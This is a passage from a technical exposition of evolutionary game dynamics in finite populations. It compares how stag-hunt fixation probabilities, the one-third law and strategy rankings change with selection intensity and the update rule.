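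| 1,000 | about 1 in 50 million | 0.1% |

ρ_A rises at first because the hare hunters' payoff advantage over a lone stag hunter shrinks as the population grows. In a population of two, the only hare hunter always meets the stag hunter and earns 3, six times as much as its opponent. In a larger population, hare hunters mostly meet each other and earn 1, so their advantage falls towards a factor of two. Up to N = 6, this outweighs the effect of having more states to pass through. Beyond that, the effect of the additional states is larger, and ρ_A falls to zero exponentially.

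The mutant has no advantage over a neutral one at N = 6, where its fixation probability ρ_A is highest, but it has one from N = 7 to about N = 164. Whether ρ_A rises or falls with N therefore does not show whether selection favours the mutant.

In the other five orderings, c is smaller than d, so a resident earns less against a mutant than against another resident. Pires and Broom's proof compares the ratio γ_k in populations of N and N + 1 for the same number of mutants k. In these games the ratio is never smaller in the larger population, and the sum for 1/ρ_A has one more term, so ρ_A falls. The argument also covers c = d, as in the stag hunt used throughout. Under the Moran process with w below 1, a stag mutant's fixation probability in that game therefore falls with every added individual, even where its advantage over a neutral mutant is growing.

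For stag hunts with c > d, Pires and Broom found that as N grows, the fixation probability can fall steadily to zero, rise and then fall, or fall, rise and fall again. They suspect that earlier studies may have missed increases in fixation probability because they used the weak-selection limit, especially where they took that limit before letting the population grow. In Pires and Broom's stag hunt, reducing w from 1 to 0.1 removes the initial rise, and the fixation probability drops from 44% at N = 2 to 33% at N = 3, because ρ_A stays close to 1/N under weak selection.

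## When the better of two strategies also changes

Whether a stag mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral one depends on the selection intensity and the population size. Under the Fermi rule, however, a stag mutant is more likely to take over hare hunters than a hare mutant is to take over stag hunters (ρ_A > ρ_B) at every intensity, including those at which selection opposes both mutants. This ranking can change with intensity under other update rules, or in games with more than two players or strategies.

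### One exponent for every intensity

As the first section showed, ρ_B/ρ_A is the product of all the step ratios γ_1 to γ_{N−1}. Under the Fermi rule γ_j is exp(−βΔ_j), where Δ_j is again A's payoff advantage when j individuals play A, so the inverse ratio is a single exponential:

$$\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B}=\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\Delta_j\Big)=\exp\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{N(a+b-c-d)}{2}-a+d\Big]\Big).$$

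In the stag hunt with N = 100, the bracket is 97, so the ratio is e^(97β), which increases with β and never falls below 1.

The sum gives every state the same weight, because a replacement in either direction has to pass through all of them. In the one-third law, state j instead has weight N − j, so states in which A is common have little weight. Equal weights move the critical threshold from one third to one half. In a large population, ρ_A exceeds ρ_B if a + b > c + d, which means that A is risk dominant.

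In a small population, the condition is a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2). The stag hunt meets it when N is at least 4. If two stag hunters earn only 2.1 each, hunting stag is barely risk dominant, and a stag mutant is more likely to take over than a hare mutant only if the population has more than 22 members.

### What the ranking means in time

If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends a share ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B) of its time at all-A. The formula comes from a chain with two states, all-A and all-B, which *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) uses for cooperators and defectors. If a mutant appears with probability μ per step, the population leaves all-B with probability μρ_A and all-A with probability μρ_B. In the long run it switches equally often in both directions, which gives the formula.

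| β (N = 100) | Stag mutants per switch to stag | Hare mutants per switch to hare | Share of time at all-stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 89 | 236 | 73% |
| 0.0616 | 100 | 39,000 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 136 | 2.2 million | 99.99% |
| 1 | 4.9 million | 7 × 10⁴⁸ | almost 100% |

At β = 0.0616, where the stag mutant loses its advantage over a neutral one, the population spends 99.7% of its time hunting stag. Stronger selection makes switches in both directions rarer, but it reduces switches to hare far more.

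These shares describe very long periods. If one mutant appears every thousand generations, a population of hare hunters at β = 1 takes about five billion generations to make its first switch. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, warn that under strong selection a coordination game can take a very long time to produce a representative sample of its long-run distribution.

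Fudenberg and colleagues show that when mutation rates are unequal, each strategy's fixation probability is weighted by the rate at which its mutants arise. If stag hunters turn into hare hunters ten times as often as the reverse, the share of time the population spends at all-stag falls from 73% to 21% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 it is still 99.9%, because selection is then strong enough to outweigh the tenfold difference in mutation rates.

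*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) gives 1/(N ln N) per step as the mutation rate below which the two-state chain is valid, or about 0.002 for N = 100. This limit can be derived by adding up, for each j, the N/j steps that a neutral Moran population spends with j mutants. The total is about N ln N, so at this rate a second mutant appears, on average, about once in the lifetime of the first one's line. Antal and colleagues require a rate far below 1/N². A neutral line that takes over needs about N² steps, so their condition makes a second mutation unlikely even during the slowest successful invasions.

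### Why intensity cannot reverse the ranking under imitation

The exponential above is specific to the Fermi rule, but its consequence holds for every rule in which an individual compares its payoff with another's and copies the other with a probability g that increases with the payoff difference. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) state that the ranking under such rules is the same at every intensity in games with two players and two strategies.

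This is because Δ_j is linear in j, so the advantages in the mirror-image states j and N − j always add up to the same number λ. In the stag hunt, for example, a lone stag hunter earns 1 less than the residents, and 99 stag hunters each earn 2.96 more than the one hare hunter among them, so λ is 1.96.

Under an imitation rule, ln(ρ_A/ρ_B) is the sum of h(βΔ_j) over all states, where

$$h(z)=\ln\frac{g(z)}{g(-z)}.$$

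This function increases with z, and h(−z) = −h(z). If λ is positive, A's advantage in one state of each pair is larger than its disadvantage in the other, so h is also larger in magnitude for the advantage. Each pair then adds a positive amount to the sum, whatever the shape of g. The sign of λ depends only on the payoffs and N, so it is the same at every intensity of selection.

Antal and colleagues extended this to any mutation rate, including rates at which the population is mostly mixed. When λ = 0, the chance of gaining an A player in state j equals the chance of losing one in state N − j, so both strategies are equally common in the long run. Raising a or b then increases the average share of A, and raising c or d reduces it. The average share of A is therefore above one half exactly when λ is positive, which is again the condition a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

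The proof needs two assumptions. Payoffs from different partners must add up, which makes Δ_j linear, and the payoff difference alone must determine how the two strategies' chances of spreading differ. The Moran process satisfies both with exponential fitness, but with fitness 1 − w + wπ it satisfies the second only in the limit of weak selection.

### Linear fitness: the average of the logarithm decides

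In the Moran process ρ_A/ρ_B is the product of f_A/f_B over all states, so the strategy with the larger sum of log fitness over all states has the larger fixation probability. With fitness equal to payoff, Fudenberg and colleagues proved that in a large population A prevails if

$$\int_0^1\ln[b+(a-b)x]\,dx>\int_0^1\ln[d+(c-d)x]\,dx.$$

Risk dominance compares the ordinary averages of the two payoffs, while this condition compares the averages of their logarithms, or equivalently their geometric means. The two comparisons can disagree because, when two strategies have the same average payoff, the one whose payoff varies less with the state of the population has the higher average logarithm.

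The example of Fudenberg and colleagues is a = 16, b = 8, c = 1, d = 24. Strategy B is risk dominant, since 25 exceeds 24. It is also payoff dominant, since everyone earns 24 if all play B and only 16 if all play A. But a B player's payoff ranges from 1 to 24, and an A player's only from 8 to 16:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average payoff | 12 | 12.5 |
| Average of the log payoff | 2.466 | 2.316 |
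| Geometric mean payoff | 11.8 | 10.1 |

The paper compares the two averages of the logarithm as 3.465 and 3.307, leaving out a −1 common to both. The second figure should be 3.316, but this does not affect the result. In a population of 100, an A mutant is about nine million times as likely to take over as a B mutant. The population therefore spends nearly all its time playing A, although each member would earn 50% more if everyone played B.

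A lone A player earns 8 among residents who earn 24, and a lone B player earns 1 among residents who earn 16. The payoff differences, 16 and 15, are almost the same, but the ratios are 3 and 16, and under this rule the ratios determine the odds. Under the Fermi rule, which uses payoff differences, ρ_A/ρ_B is e^(−42β) for N = 100, so B has the higher fixation probability at every intensity β > 0.

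In this game, the ranking under the Moran process does depend on selection intensity. With fitness 1 − w + wπ, lowering w is equivalent to adding a larger constant, (1 − w)/w, to all four payoffs. This reduces the relative variation in fitness, so the logarithm penalises B less. In a large population the ranking changes at w ≈ 0.036, where fitness ranges from 1 to 1.83. All-B prevails below this value and all-A above it.

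The intensity at which the ranking changes does not approach zero as the population grows, unlike the intensity at which ρ_A crosses 1/N. The relevant averages are taken over frequencies, and N only multiplies their difference, so the order of the limits matters little when comparing ρ_A with ρ_B. Sample and Allen proved that ρ_A exceeds ρ_B under the same condition, a + b > c + d, whether the intensity goes to zero before or after the population becomes large. For the ranking, weak selection means only that w is small, and Nw can be arbitrarily large.

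In the stag hunt with N = 100, the ranking of the two strategies under linear fitness stays the same at almost every w. Hare hunters have fitness 1 in every state, so ln(ρ_A/ρ_B) is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of w, which is concave. It is zero at w = 0 and has a positive slope there, so it can return to zero only once. It does so when w is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, because a lone stag hunter then has almost no chance of reproducing.

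### Why economists' models selected risk dominance

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which the currently more successful strategy spreads while mutations keep occurring. They found that in symmetric two-strategy games where each strategy is the only best reply to itself, a large population ends up with the risk-dominant strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues note that Peyton Young's model, published the same year, also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium as mutations become rare.

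In these models the population moves against the payoff difference only by mutation. In the stag hunt with N = 100, leaving all-hare takes 26 stag mutants at about the same time, since any smaller group dies out, while leaving all-stag takes 75 hare mutants. If each individual mutates with a small probability ε, these events have probabilities of the order of ε²⁶ and ε⁷⁵, so the population is almost always at all-stag when ε is tiny. The model therefore selects the strategy that needs fewer mutants to take over, which is the risk-dominant one. In the game of Fudenberg and colleagues, B needs 49 mutants to replace A, and A needs 52 to replace B, so this kind of model selects B.

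In the Moran process one mutant is enough, because chance can carry its descendants through all the states in which they are at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage in each state therefore matters as well as the number of states. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, describe this as the difference between "jumping over" a basin of attraction and having to "swim upstream" through it. In the game of Fudenberg and colleagues, the exponent from the section on finite selection is 0.30 per individual for an A mutant and 0.45 for a B mutant. The A mutant's descendants have slightly further to go, 52% of the population instead of 48%, but their disadvantage along the way is much smaller.

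The two kinds of model also differ in how long a switch takes. Binmore and Samuelson compared them for a population of 100 with a mutation rate of 0.001, in a game where a strategy becomes the better reply once 33 opponents play it. The expected wait was about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in the model of Mailath and colleagues and 300,000 in Binmore and Samuelson's.

In their model, which is not a Moran process, individuals abandon a strategy if their payoff plus a random term falls short of a fixed aspiration, and then usually copy a random member of the population. The strategy whose abandonment probability has the lower average logarithm prevails. In one example, X players abandon their strategy with probability 0 when everyone plays X and 0.75 when everyone plays Y. For Y players, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5. Neither strategy risk-dominates the other, but the long-run odds in favour of X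 grow like (4/3)^N because X players rarely abandon X when it is common. A small change to the game can make Y risk dominant while X still prevails.

In Binmore and Samuelson's model, variation in payoffs helps a strategy because it lowers the average logarithm of the chance of being abandoned. In the Moran process studied by Fudenberg and colleagues, variation hurts a strategy because it lowers the average logarithm of the chance of reproducing. A strategy that is both risk dominant and payoff dominant therefore always prevails in the first model but can lose in the second.

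Even if individuals choose best replies, the form of their errors can change which state is selected. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, considered two-strategy games, including games with payoffs nonlinear in the frequencies, and a wide class of noisy best-reply rules. All of these rules select the same strategy only if it satisfies stochastic dominance, a stricter condition than risk dominance. This result holds whether the noise vanishes before or after the population becomes large.

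Under imitation, the order in which the limits of rare mutation and large population size are taken can matter, because a strategy that has died out cannot return by copying. Sandholm later showed in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (2012) that the order does not matter if each strategy has at least one individual who always plays it.

### Three players

With three players per encounter, Δ_j is no longer linear in j, and its values at mirror-image states no longer add up to the same number for every pair. Under the Fermi rule, the ranking of the two strategies still cannot change with selection strength, because ln(ρ_A/ρ_B) is still β times a sum that does not depend on β. Wu and colleagues found that the ranking can change under a very similar S-shaped rule based on the error function.

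Suppose that in a stag hunt played in groups of three, a stag hunter earns 2.8 if both partners hunt stag and nothing otherwise, while a hare hunter always earns 1. In a large population with a fraction x of stag hunters, the payoff advantage of stag hunters over hare hunters is 2.8x² − 1. This advantage averages about −0.07 over all x from 0 to 1, so the Fermi rule favours hare hunting over stag hunting at every intensity of selection.

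Under the error-function rule, h(z) grows in proportion to z for small z but roughly like z² for large z. Weak selection therefore favours hare hunting here too. Strong selection effectively squares the payoff differences, keeping their signs, before adding them up. Squaring helps the stag hunters because their greatest advantage is 1.8 and their greatest disadvantage is 1. The average becomes +0.06, so strong selection favours stag hunting.

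### Three or more strategies

If there are three strategies, the population moves between three uniform states, and six fixation probabilities determine how much time it spends in each. With equal mutation rates, Fudenberg and colleagues give the share of strategy i as proportional to

$$\rho_{ji}\rho_{ki}+\rho_{ji}\rho_{kj}+\rho_{ki}\rho_{jk},$$

where ρ_ji is the probability that a single i mutant takes over a population of j players. The three terms are the three ways of getting to i from both other states, either directly or with one route passing through the other.

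The ranking now depends on sums of products, and selection intensity can change it even under the Fermi rule. Wu and colleagues explain this through risk dominance. Under strong selection, the flow between any two strategies goes towards the risk-dominant one, however small its margin. The size of each margin matters when selection is weak. The review *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives the margin of strategy i over strategy j as a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj, where a_ij is what i earns against j. In a large population with rare mutations, weak selection favours strategies whose average margin is positive.

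The following game shows the effect. Each row lists what a strategy earns against itself and the two others.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Strategy 1 has a margin of 0.2 over each of the others, while strategy 2 has a margin of 2 over strategy 3. The sums are 0.4 for strategy 1, 1.8 for strategy 2 and −2.2 for strategy 3. With N = 100 under the Fermi rule, the formula gives these shares of time:

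| β | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | almost 0 |

Strategy 2 leads under weak selection because it so often replaces strategy 3. It loses the lead near β = 0.06, because strategy 3 is rare by then and strategy 1 nearly always wins the slow contest against strategy 2.

Wu and colleagues open with a similar reversal in a public goods game. Cooperators contribute to a common pool, defectors benefit without contributing, and punishers contribute and also give up some of their own payoff to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common at moderate intensities. This reversal occurs whether fitness is a linear or an exponential function of payoff.

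In about a quarter of three-strategy games with randomly drawn payoffs, the ranking of the strategies changed at least once over a wide range of selection intensities under the Fermi rule. This proportion rises quickly with the number of strategies, soon passing one half and approaching one for large numbers. Uniform and normal distributions of payoffs gave similar results. Real games do not have random payoffs, so these figures do not measure how often such changes occur in nature.

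Comparing strategies only at the two extremes of selection intensity can miss a reversal in between. Wu and colleagues proved that for any smooth, strictly increasing imitation rule, any sufficiently large population and any chosen intensity, there is a three-strategy game in which at least two strategies swap ranks in abundance at that intensity, even though all three are equally common at zero and at infinite intensity.

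Selection between more than two strategies in a coordination game can also go against every pairwise comparison of risk dominance. Fudenberg and colleagues give such a game for the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 1 | 24 |

Strategy 3 risk-dominates both other strategies and gives the highest payoff if everyone adopts it, but a large population spends almost all its time playing strategy 1. Strategy 3's contest with each of the others is exactly the two-strategy game with payoffs 16, 8, 1 and 24, which strategy 3 loses because its payoff varies too much.

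## How the update rule changes the result

Most of the numbers so far come from the Fermi process. Modellers often pick an update rule for convenience. In *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015) criticise the habit of treating imitation rules and fitness-based rules as interchangeable. In a well-mixed population, the common rules give matching results when selection is weak enough. Under stronger selection, a mutant's chance of fixation can differ by many orders of magnitude between rules, and in some games the reversal happens under one rule but not another.

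### Imitation rules agree to second order

Under an imitation rule, an individual copies another with probability g, which depends on β times the payoff difference. The previous section wrote the logarithm of the odds of gaining rather than losing an A player as h(βΔ_j), with h(z) = ln[g(z)/g(−z)]. Swapping z and −z only changes the sign of h, so its expansion around zero has no squared term:

$$h(z)=\kappa z+O(z^3),\qquad \kappa=\frac{2g'(0)}{g(0)}.$$

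Any two smooth rules with κ > 0 therefore have the same odds up to terms of order β³ once β is replaced by β/κ. This is why all such rules give the same fixation probability to second order, as Wu and colleagues showed in *Universality of weak selection*. In the stag hunt with N = 100, the shared expansion is 0.01 + 0.158β − 3.9β², where β is the rescaled intensity.

For example, reluctant imitators copy with probability 1/(1 + e^(r−z)). With r = 2, an individual copies an equally successful partner 12% of the time, compared with 50% when r = 0. The constant κ rises from 1 to 1.76, which has the same effect on ρ_A as raising a small β by 76%. κ rises because a given payoff difference changes a low copying probability by a larger proportion.

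Update rules differ more in how long an invasion takes. In a population of 100, a successful neutral invasion takes 19,800 steps on average under the Fermi rule and 9,900 under the Moran rule. At β = 0.001, a successful stag invasion is about 1.1% faster than a neutral one under both rules. The second-order term for the invasion time also contains g″(0), so no rescaling of β makes that term the same for all imitation rules.

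### Moran processes also respond to the level of payoffs

In a Moran process, a function f turns β times payoff into fitness, with f(0) = 1. The odds are then γ_j = f(βπ_B)/f(βπ_A), and

$$\ln\gamma_j\approx-f'(0)\,\beta\Delta_j+\frac{f'(0)^2-f''(0)}{2}\,\beta^2\,(\pi_A^2-\pi_B^2).$$

The second term does not depend on the payoff difference alone, and it brings in the curvature of f. For linear fitness, f(z) = 1 + z, the formula becomes

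$$\ln\gamma_j\approx-\beta\Delta_j\Big[1-\frac{\beta(\pi_A+\pi_B)}{2}\Big],$$

so a given payoff difference matters less when both players earn more. In the stag hunt this changes the second-order coefficient of ρ_A from −3.9 to −4.3.

The effect is large when selection is strong. If fitness is 1 + w × payoff and w = 1, a lone stag hunter among 99 hare hunters takes over with a probability of 1 in 50,000. Giving everyone one extra hare, whatever they do, raises that probability to 1 in 2,850, whereas under the Fermi rule the extra hare does not change the probability.

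For exponential fitness, f″(0) equals f′(0)² and the second term vanishes. The higher terms vanish too, because e^(βπ_B)/e^(βπ_A) is exactly the Fermi ratio. Wu, Bauer and colleagues proved that this is the only such match. They asked when a fitness function f and an imitation function g give the same fixation probability in every game at every intensity. It has to hold in games with constant payoffs x and y, where every γ_j is the same number and 1/ρ_A is a strictly increasing function of it. The two processes must therefore have identical odds:

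$$\frac{f(x)}{f(y)}=\frac{g(x-y)}{g(y-x)}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on x − y, and exponentials are the only increasing functions f whose ratios depend only on this difference. If g(z) + g(−z) = 1, as when one of the two individuals always copies the other, then g must be the Fermi function. Otherwise g can be the Fermi function times any factor that is the same for z and −z, provided that g remains an increasing probability. Such a factor changes how often individuals copy but not the odds of which one copies the other.

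Every other fitness function also has a matching imitation rule, but that rule depends on both payoffs, not just on their difference. An individual copies a partner with probability f(partner)/(f(own) + f(partner)). Recent papers often start from this rule and then choose exponential fitness, which turns it into the Fermi rule. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) does so, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* adds that weak selection reduces the rule to a linear comparison of payoffs. With exponential fitness, a modeller can switch between the Moran and Fermi processes without changing any fixation probability, but assumes that the level of payoffs has no effect.

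### The reversal under linear fitness

An earlier section proved that ρ_A crosses 1/N at most once under the Fermi rule and left open whether this also holds for linear fitness. For the stag hunt it does. A hare hunter always earns d, so the ratio of the two fitnesses is

$$\frac{f_A}{f_B}=\frac{1+w\pi_A}{1+wd}=1+s(\pi_A-d),\qquad s=\frac{w}{1+wd}.$$

The logarithm of each γ_j is −ln(1 + s(π_A − d)), which is convex in s. Sums and exponentials of convex functions are convex, so 1/ρ_A is also convex in s. Because s increases with w, 1/ρ_A can return to its neutral value N at most once as w increases. This holds for every coordination game with c = d.

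In the stag hunt with N = 100, the stag mutant loses its advantage at w = 0.0620 with linear fitness and at β = 0.0616 under the Fermi rule. The values are close because linear fitness weakens both the mutants' disadvantage below the threshold and their advantage above it, and these two effects almost cancel near the reversal.

At stronger selection the differences between the update rules no longer cancel, because only the states below the threshold matter. A lone stag hunter at w = 1 has half the fitness of a hare hunter, so the odds against it are 2 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under the Fermi rule at β = 1. The exponent B is 0.077 per individual instead of 0.125. Over the whole invasion, this makes the mutant about a hundred times more likely to succeed than under the Fermi rule.

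| Update rule | Intensity at which the stag mutant loses its advantage | ρ_A at intensity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi, or Moran with exponential fitness | 0.0616 | 1 in 4.9 million |
| Moran with fitness 1 + w × payoff | 0.0620 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Local imitation | 0.091 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Moran with exponential fitness and selection on both birth and death | 0.031 | 1 in 1.4 trillion |

Local imitation is one of the update rules that Assaf and Mobilia compare. Under this rule, an individual copies another with probability ½(1 + w × payoff difference), with payoff differences scaled so that the largest possible is 1. The selection intensity w cannot exceed 1, so the last column shows the strongest selection the rule allows.

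Linear fitness also limits how strong selection can become, because s stays below 1/d however large w is. Taylor and colleagues' game from the first section (a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2, d = 2) shows the effect. In a population of 50, the mutant loses its advantage near β = 0.75 under the Fermi rule. Under linear fitness, s can only approach about 0.5, and the mutant is still favoured over a neutral one when w is infinite and fitness is proportional to payoff. A reversal that is certain under the Fermi rule when the lone mutant earns less than the residents can therefore be absent under linear fitness. In a sufficiently large population, however, selection near the limit of 0.5 opposes the mutant under linear fitness too.

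Wu, Bauer and colleagues point out that the possible limits of the fixation probability under infinitely strong selection depend on the update rule. Under the Fermi rule, the limit can only be 0 or one of the fractions 1/N, 1/(N − 1), …, 1/2, 1. With linear fitness, it can be any number above 0 and up to 1. In the stag hunt where a stag hunter without a partner still gets half a hare (b = 0.5), the fixation probability of a single stag hunter goes to 0 under the Fermi rule as β grows. Under linear fitness, it never falls below 1 in 1,450 in a population of 100, because a lone stag hunter always has at least half the fitness of a resident.

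The choice of fitness function can even change which strategy has the larger fixation probability, as the previous section showed for a game with widely varying payoffs.

### Rules that break the one-third law

The one-third law needs a first-order response to payoff differences. Wu and colleagues constructed an imitation rule without one, in which an individual copies another with probability

$$g(\beta\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\beta\Delta)^3]}.$$

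The rule looks reasonable, since it is smooth and individuals copy higher earners more often. But its slope is zero at equal payoffs, so the terms of order β and β² in ρ_A vanish. What remains is the Fermi process with every payoff difference cubed and β³ in place of β. In a large population, the condition for an advantage under the weakest selection is therefore

$$\int_0^1(1-x)(x-x^*)^3\,dx>0,$$

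which is equivalent to 1 − 5x\* + 10x\*² − 10x\*³ > 0, or x\* < 0.377.

The critical frequency is higher because cubing gives more weight to large payoff differences. If x\* is below one half, the largest differences occur where A is common, and they favour A. In a stag hunt with a = 2.8, x\* is 0.357, and weak selection opposes the stag mutant under the Fermi rule but favours it under the cubic rule. The convexity proof still works with β³ as the variable, so a stag mutant that starts with an advantage loses it exactly once as selection strengthens.

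Wu and colleagues give a similar example for the Moran process, with fitness 1 + (βπ)³. Whether weak selection favours the mutant then depends on the cubes of the payoffs themselves, so no single critical frequency applies to all games. In a large population where a stag hunter earns ax and a hare hunter earns 1, weak selection favours a stag-hunting mutant if a³ > 10, which means a above 2.15 and x\* below 0.46. If everyone receives one extra hare, the limit on x\* falls to 0.41, although the extra hare does not change x\* in any game.

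*Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) classifies such cases by the sign of a coefficient that depends on how payoffs translate into fitness and imitation. If the coefficient is positive, the one-third law holds. If it is negative, the inequality reverses and selection favours mutants with x\* above 1/3. If it is zero, as in both cubic examples, the higher-order terms determine the result.

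### Why "copy whoever does better" has no weak-selection limit

Many models use a simpler rule in which an individual copies another only if the other earns more. The Fermi rule becomes this rule under infinitely strong selection. A lone stag hunter earns less than the hare hunters, so it always dies out. Multiplying all payoffs by a small β does not change who earns more, so the stag hunter's fixation probability ρ_A is exactly zero for every β > 0. It therefore does not approach 1/N as β goes to zero, and there is no small deviation from neutrality to calculate.

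The same is true if individuals copy higher earners with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. A small β then makes copying rare, but individuals still never copy lower earners. Wu and colleagues therefore require that g is differentiable at zero and that g(0) > 0.

Weak selection becomes meaningful again if individuals make mistakes. Suppose they copy a higher earner with probability ½ + δ and a lower earner with probability ½ − δ. As δ goes to zero, ρ_A approaches 1/N. Since only the sign of the payoff difference matters, the mutant is favoured in a large population if the weights 1 − x above the threshold x\* add up to more than those below it. This gives (1 − x\*)² > ½, or x\* < 0.293.

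| How the odds respond to the payoff difference | Critical frequency |
|---|---|
| only to its sign | 0.293 |
| in proportion to it | 0.333 |
| in proportion to its cube | 0.377 |

In a stag hunt with a = 3.2, where the threshold is 0.3125, the first rule opposes the stag mutant and the other two favour it. So an experimenter who wants to apply the one-third law to people has to know that their responses to small payoff differences are roughly proportional to those differences.

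### Selection on death

Payoffs can affect survival as well as reproduction. In the process of Altrock and Traulsen, an individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to exp(β_b π), and its chance of dying is proportional to exp(−β_d π). Multiplying the two effects gives

$$\gamma_j=e^{-(\beta_b+\beta_d)\Delta_j}.$$

Fixation probabilities depend only on the sum of the selection intensities on birth and death, so selection that acts only on death gives the same fixation probabilities as selection of the same intensity that acts only on birth. The last rule in the comparison table, which applies equal intensities to birth and death, has the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi process at twice that intensity.

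When fitness is linear, making the chance of dying inversely proportional to fitness squares every γ_j. Selection on death strengthens the barrier that a mutant has to cross under this rule too.

In a structured population, it does matter whether selection acts on birth or on death (see the next section).

### Replacing a whole generation at once

In the Wright–Fisher process, weak selection has twice the effect it has in the Moran process. In a large population, the stag mutant therefore loses its advantage at about half the selection intensity at which it does in the Moran process.

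*Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* derives this from a diffusion approximation that requires Nw² to be small. In one generation, selection changes the frequency by an amount of order w, and chance changes it by an amount of order 1/√N. If Nw² is small, selection changes the frequency much less than chance does in each generation, although selection can dominate over many generations. In a population of 10,000, w has to be well below 0.01.

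Under stronger selection, the exact birth-death formula is not available, but the first stage of an invasion is still easy to analyse. While stag hunters are rare, each leaves a random number of offspring that follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the ratio of its fitness to a hare hunter's. If i stag hunters are present, their chance of taking over grows in proportion to qⁱ − 1, where q is the solution other than 1 of

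$$q=e^{m(q-1)}.$$

In the stag hunt at w = 1, m is ½ and q is 3.5, while the corresponding factor in the Moran process is 1/m = 2. Each step near the bottom of the staircase is therefore 3.5 times as high as the one before it instead of twice as high, so the lone mutant's chances are even smaller.

A Wright–Fisher population can in principle cross the threshold in a single generation, but this is extremely unlikely. At w = 1, a lone stag hunter would need to be the parent of at least 26 of the next 100 individuals, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁶.

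Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2016), in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, proved upper and lower bounds on the fixation probability that hold under strong selection. Both have the form (1 − ρⁱ)/(1 − ρᴺ) for i initial mutants, with different constants ρ between 0 and 1. As N grows, the fixation probability approaches 1 − qⁱ for some q below 1. The proof assumes that one strategy has the higher fitness in every state, which excludes coordination games. For coordination games, *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* concludes that if w is fixed and N grows, selection favours neither strategy replacing the other, as in the Moran process.

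### Very large families

All the rules above limit how many offspring one individual can have, at least in a typical generation. In some species, such as the Pacific oyster, a single parent may produce a large share of the next generation. Eldon and Wakeley introduced a model of this kind in 2006, and *On the stochastic evolution of finite populations* (2016) treats it in the same framework as imitation rules. At each step, one parent and its offspring form a family of U individuals, where U is a random number between 2 and N. The Moran process is the special case in which U is always 2.

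The ancestry argument of Pfaffelhuber and Vogt from the section on weak selection shows how large families change the one-third law. The critical frequency is the weight of the case in which the partner's line has merged with the A player's line but not with that of the competing B player. If lines merge only in pairs, this weight is 1/3. If all three can merge at once, it is

$$\frac13\times\text{(probability that the first merger involves only two lines)}.$$

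When large families occur, the critical frequency is always below 1/3, so the mutant needs a lower threshold to be favoured. Some invasions jump from few mutants to many without passing through the states in between, so a mutant's descendants meet each other less often before the outcome is settled.

Suppose that mergers come almost entirely from events in which one family makes up a fraction ψ of the population. Two given lines then merge without the third with a probability proportional to ψ²(1 − ψ), and all three merge with a probability proportional to ψ³. The critical frequency is

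$$\frac{1-\psi}{3-2\psi}.$$

The boundary is 0.32 for families of 10% of the population and 0.25 for families of 50%. With 50% families, the stag hunt with a = 4 is exactly at the boundary, so weak selection no longer clearly favours the stag mutant.

Even rare large families can have an effect. In a population of 100, suppose that one step in 1,250 produces a family half the size of the population and all others are ordinary Moran steps. Half of all pairwise mergers then come from large families, and the critical frequency is 0.30.

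Under strong selection, large families help the mutant instead. With exponential fitness at β = 1, a lone stag hunter and its descendants produce about 0.6 offspring in total before they die out. One birth event in 1,250 produces a large family. If the parent is a stag hunter, at least half of the population then hunts stag, which is far above the threshold. The mutant's chance of taking over is therefore roughly 0.05%, about two thousand times its chance in the ordinary Moran process. The exponential law of the earlier sections depends on the assumption that an invasion passes through every state below the threshold, and a large family lets the mutants skip those states.

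## Population structure and changing population size

In a well-mixed population of size N, the number of states in which stag hunters earn less than hare hunters grows in proportion to N. If individuals meet only their neighbours, a stag hunter can earn more than the surrounding hare hunters once one of its neighbours is also a stag hunter. The number of states in which stag hunters earn less then no longer depends on N.

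### The stag hunt on a cycle

Suppose the 100 individuals stand in a circle and each plays only its two neighbours. An individual's payoff is its average from these two games, and its fitness is exp(β × payoff). Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces one of the two neighbours at random. The mutant's descendants therefore form a single unbroken cluster. The size of this cluster is enough to describe the whole population, so the exact formula for ρ_A still applies.

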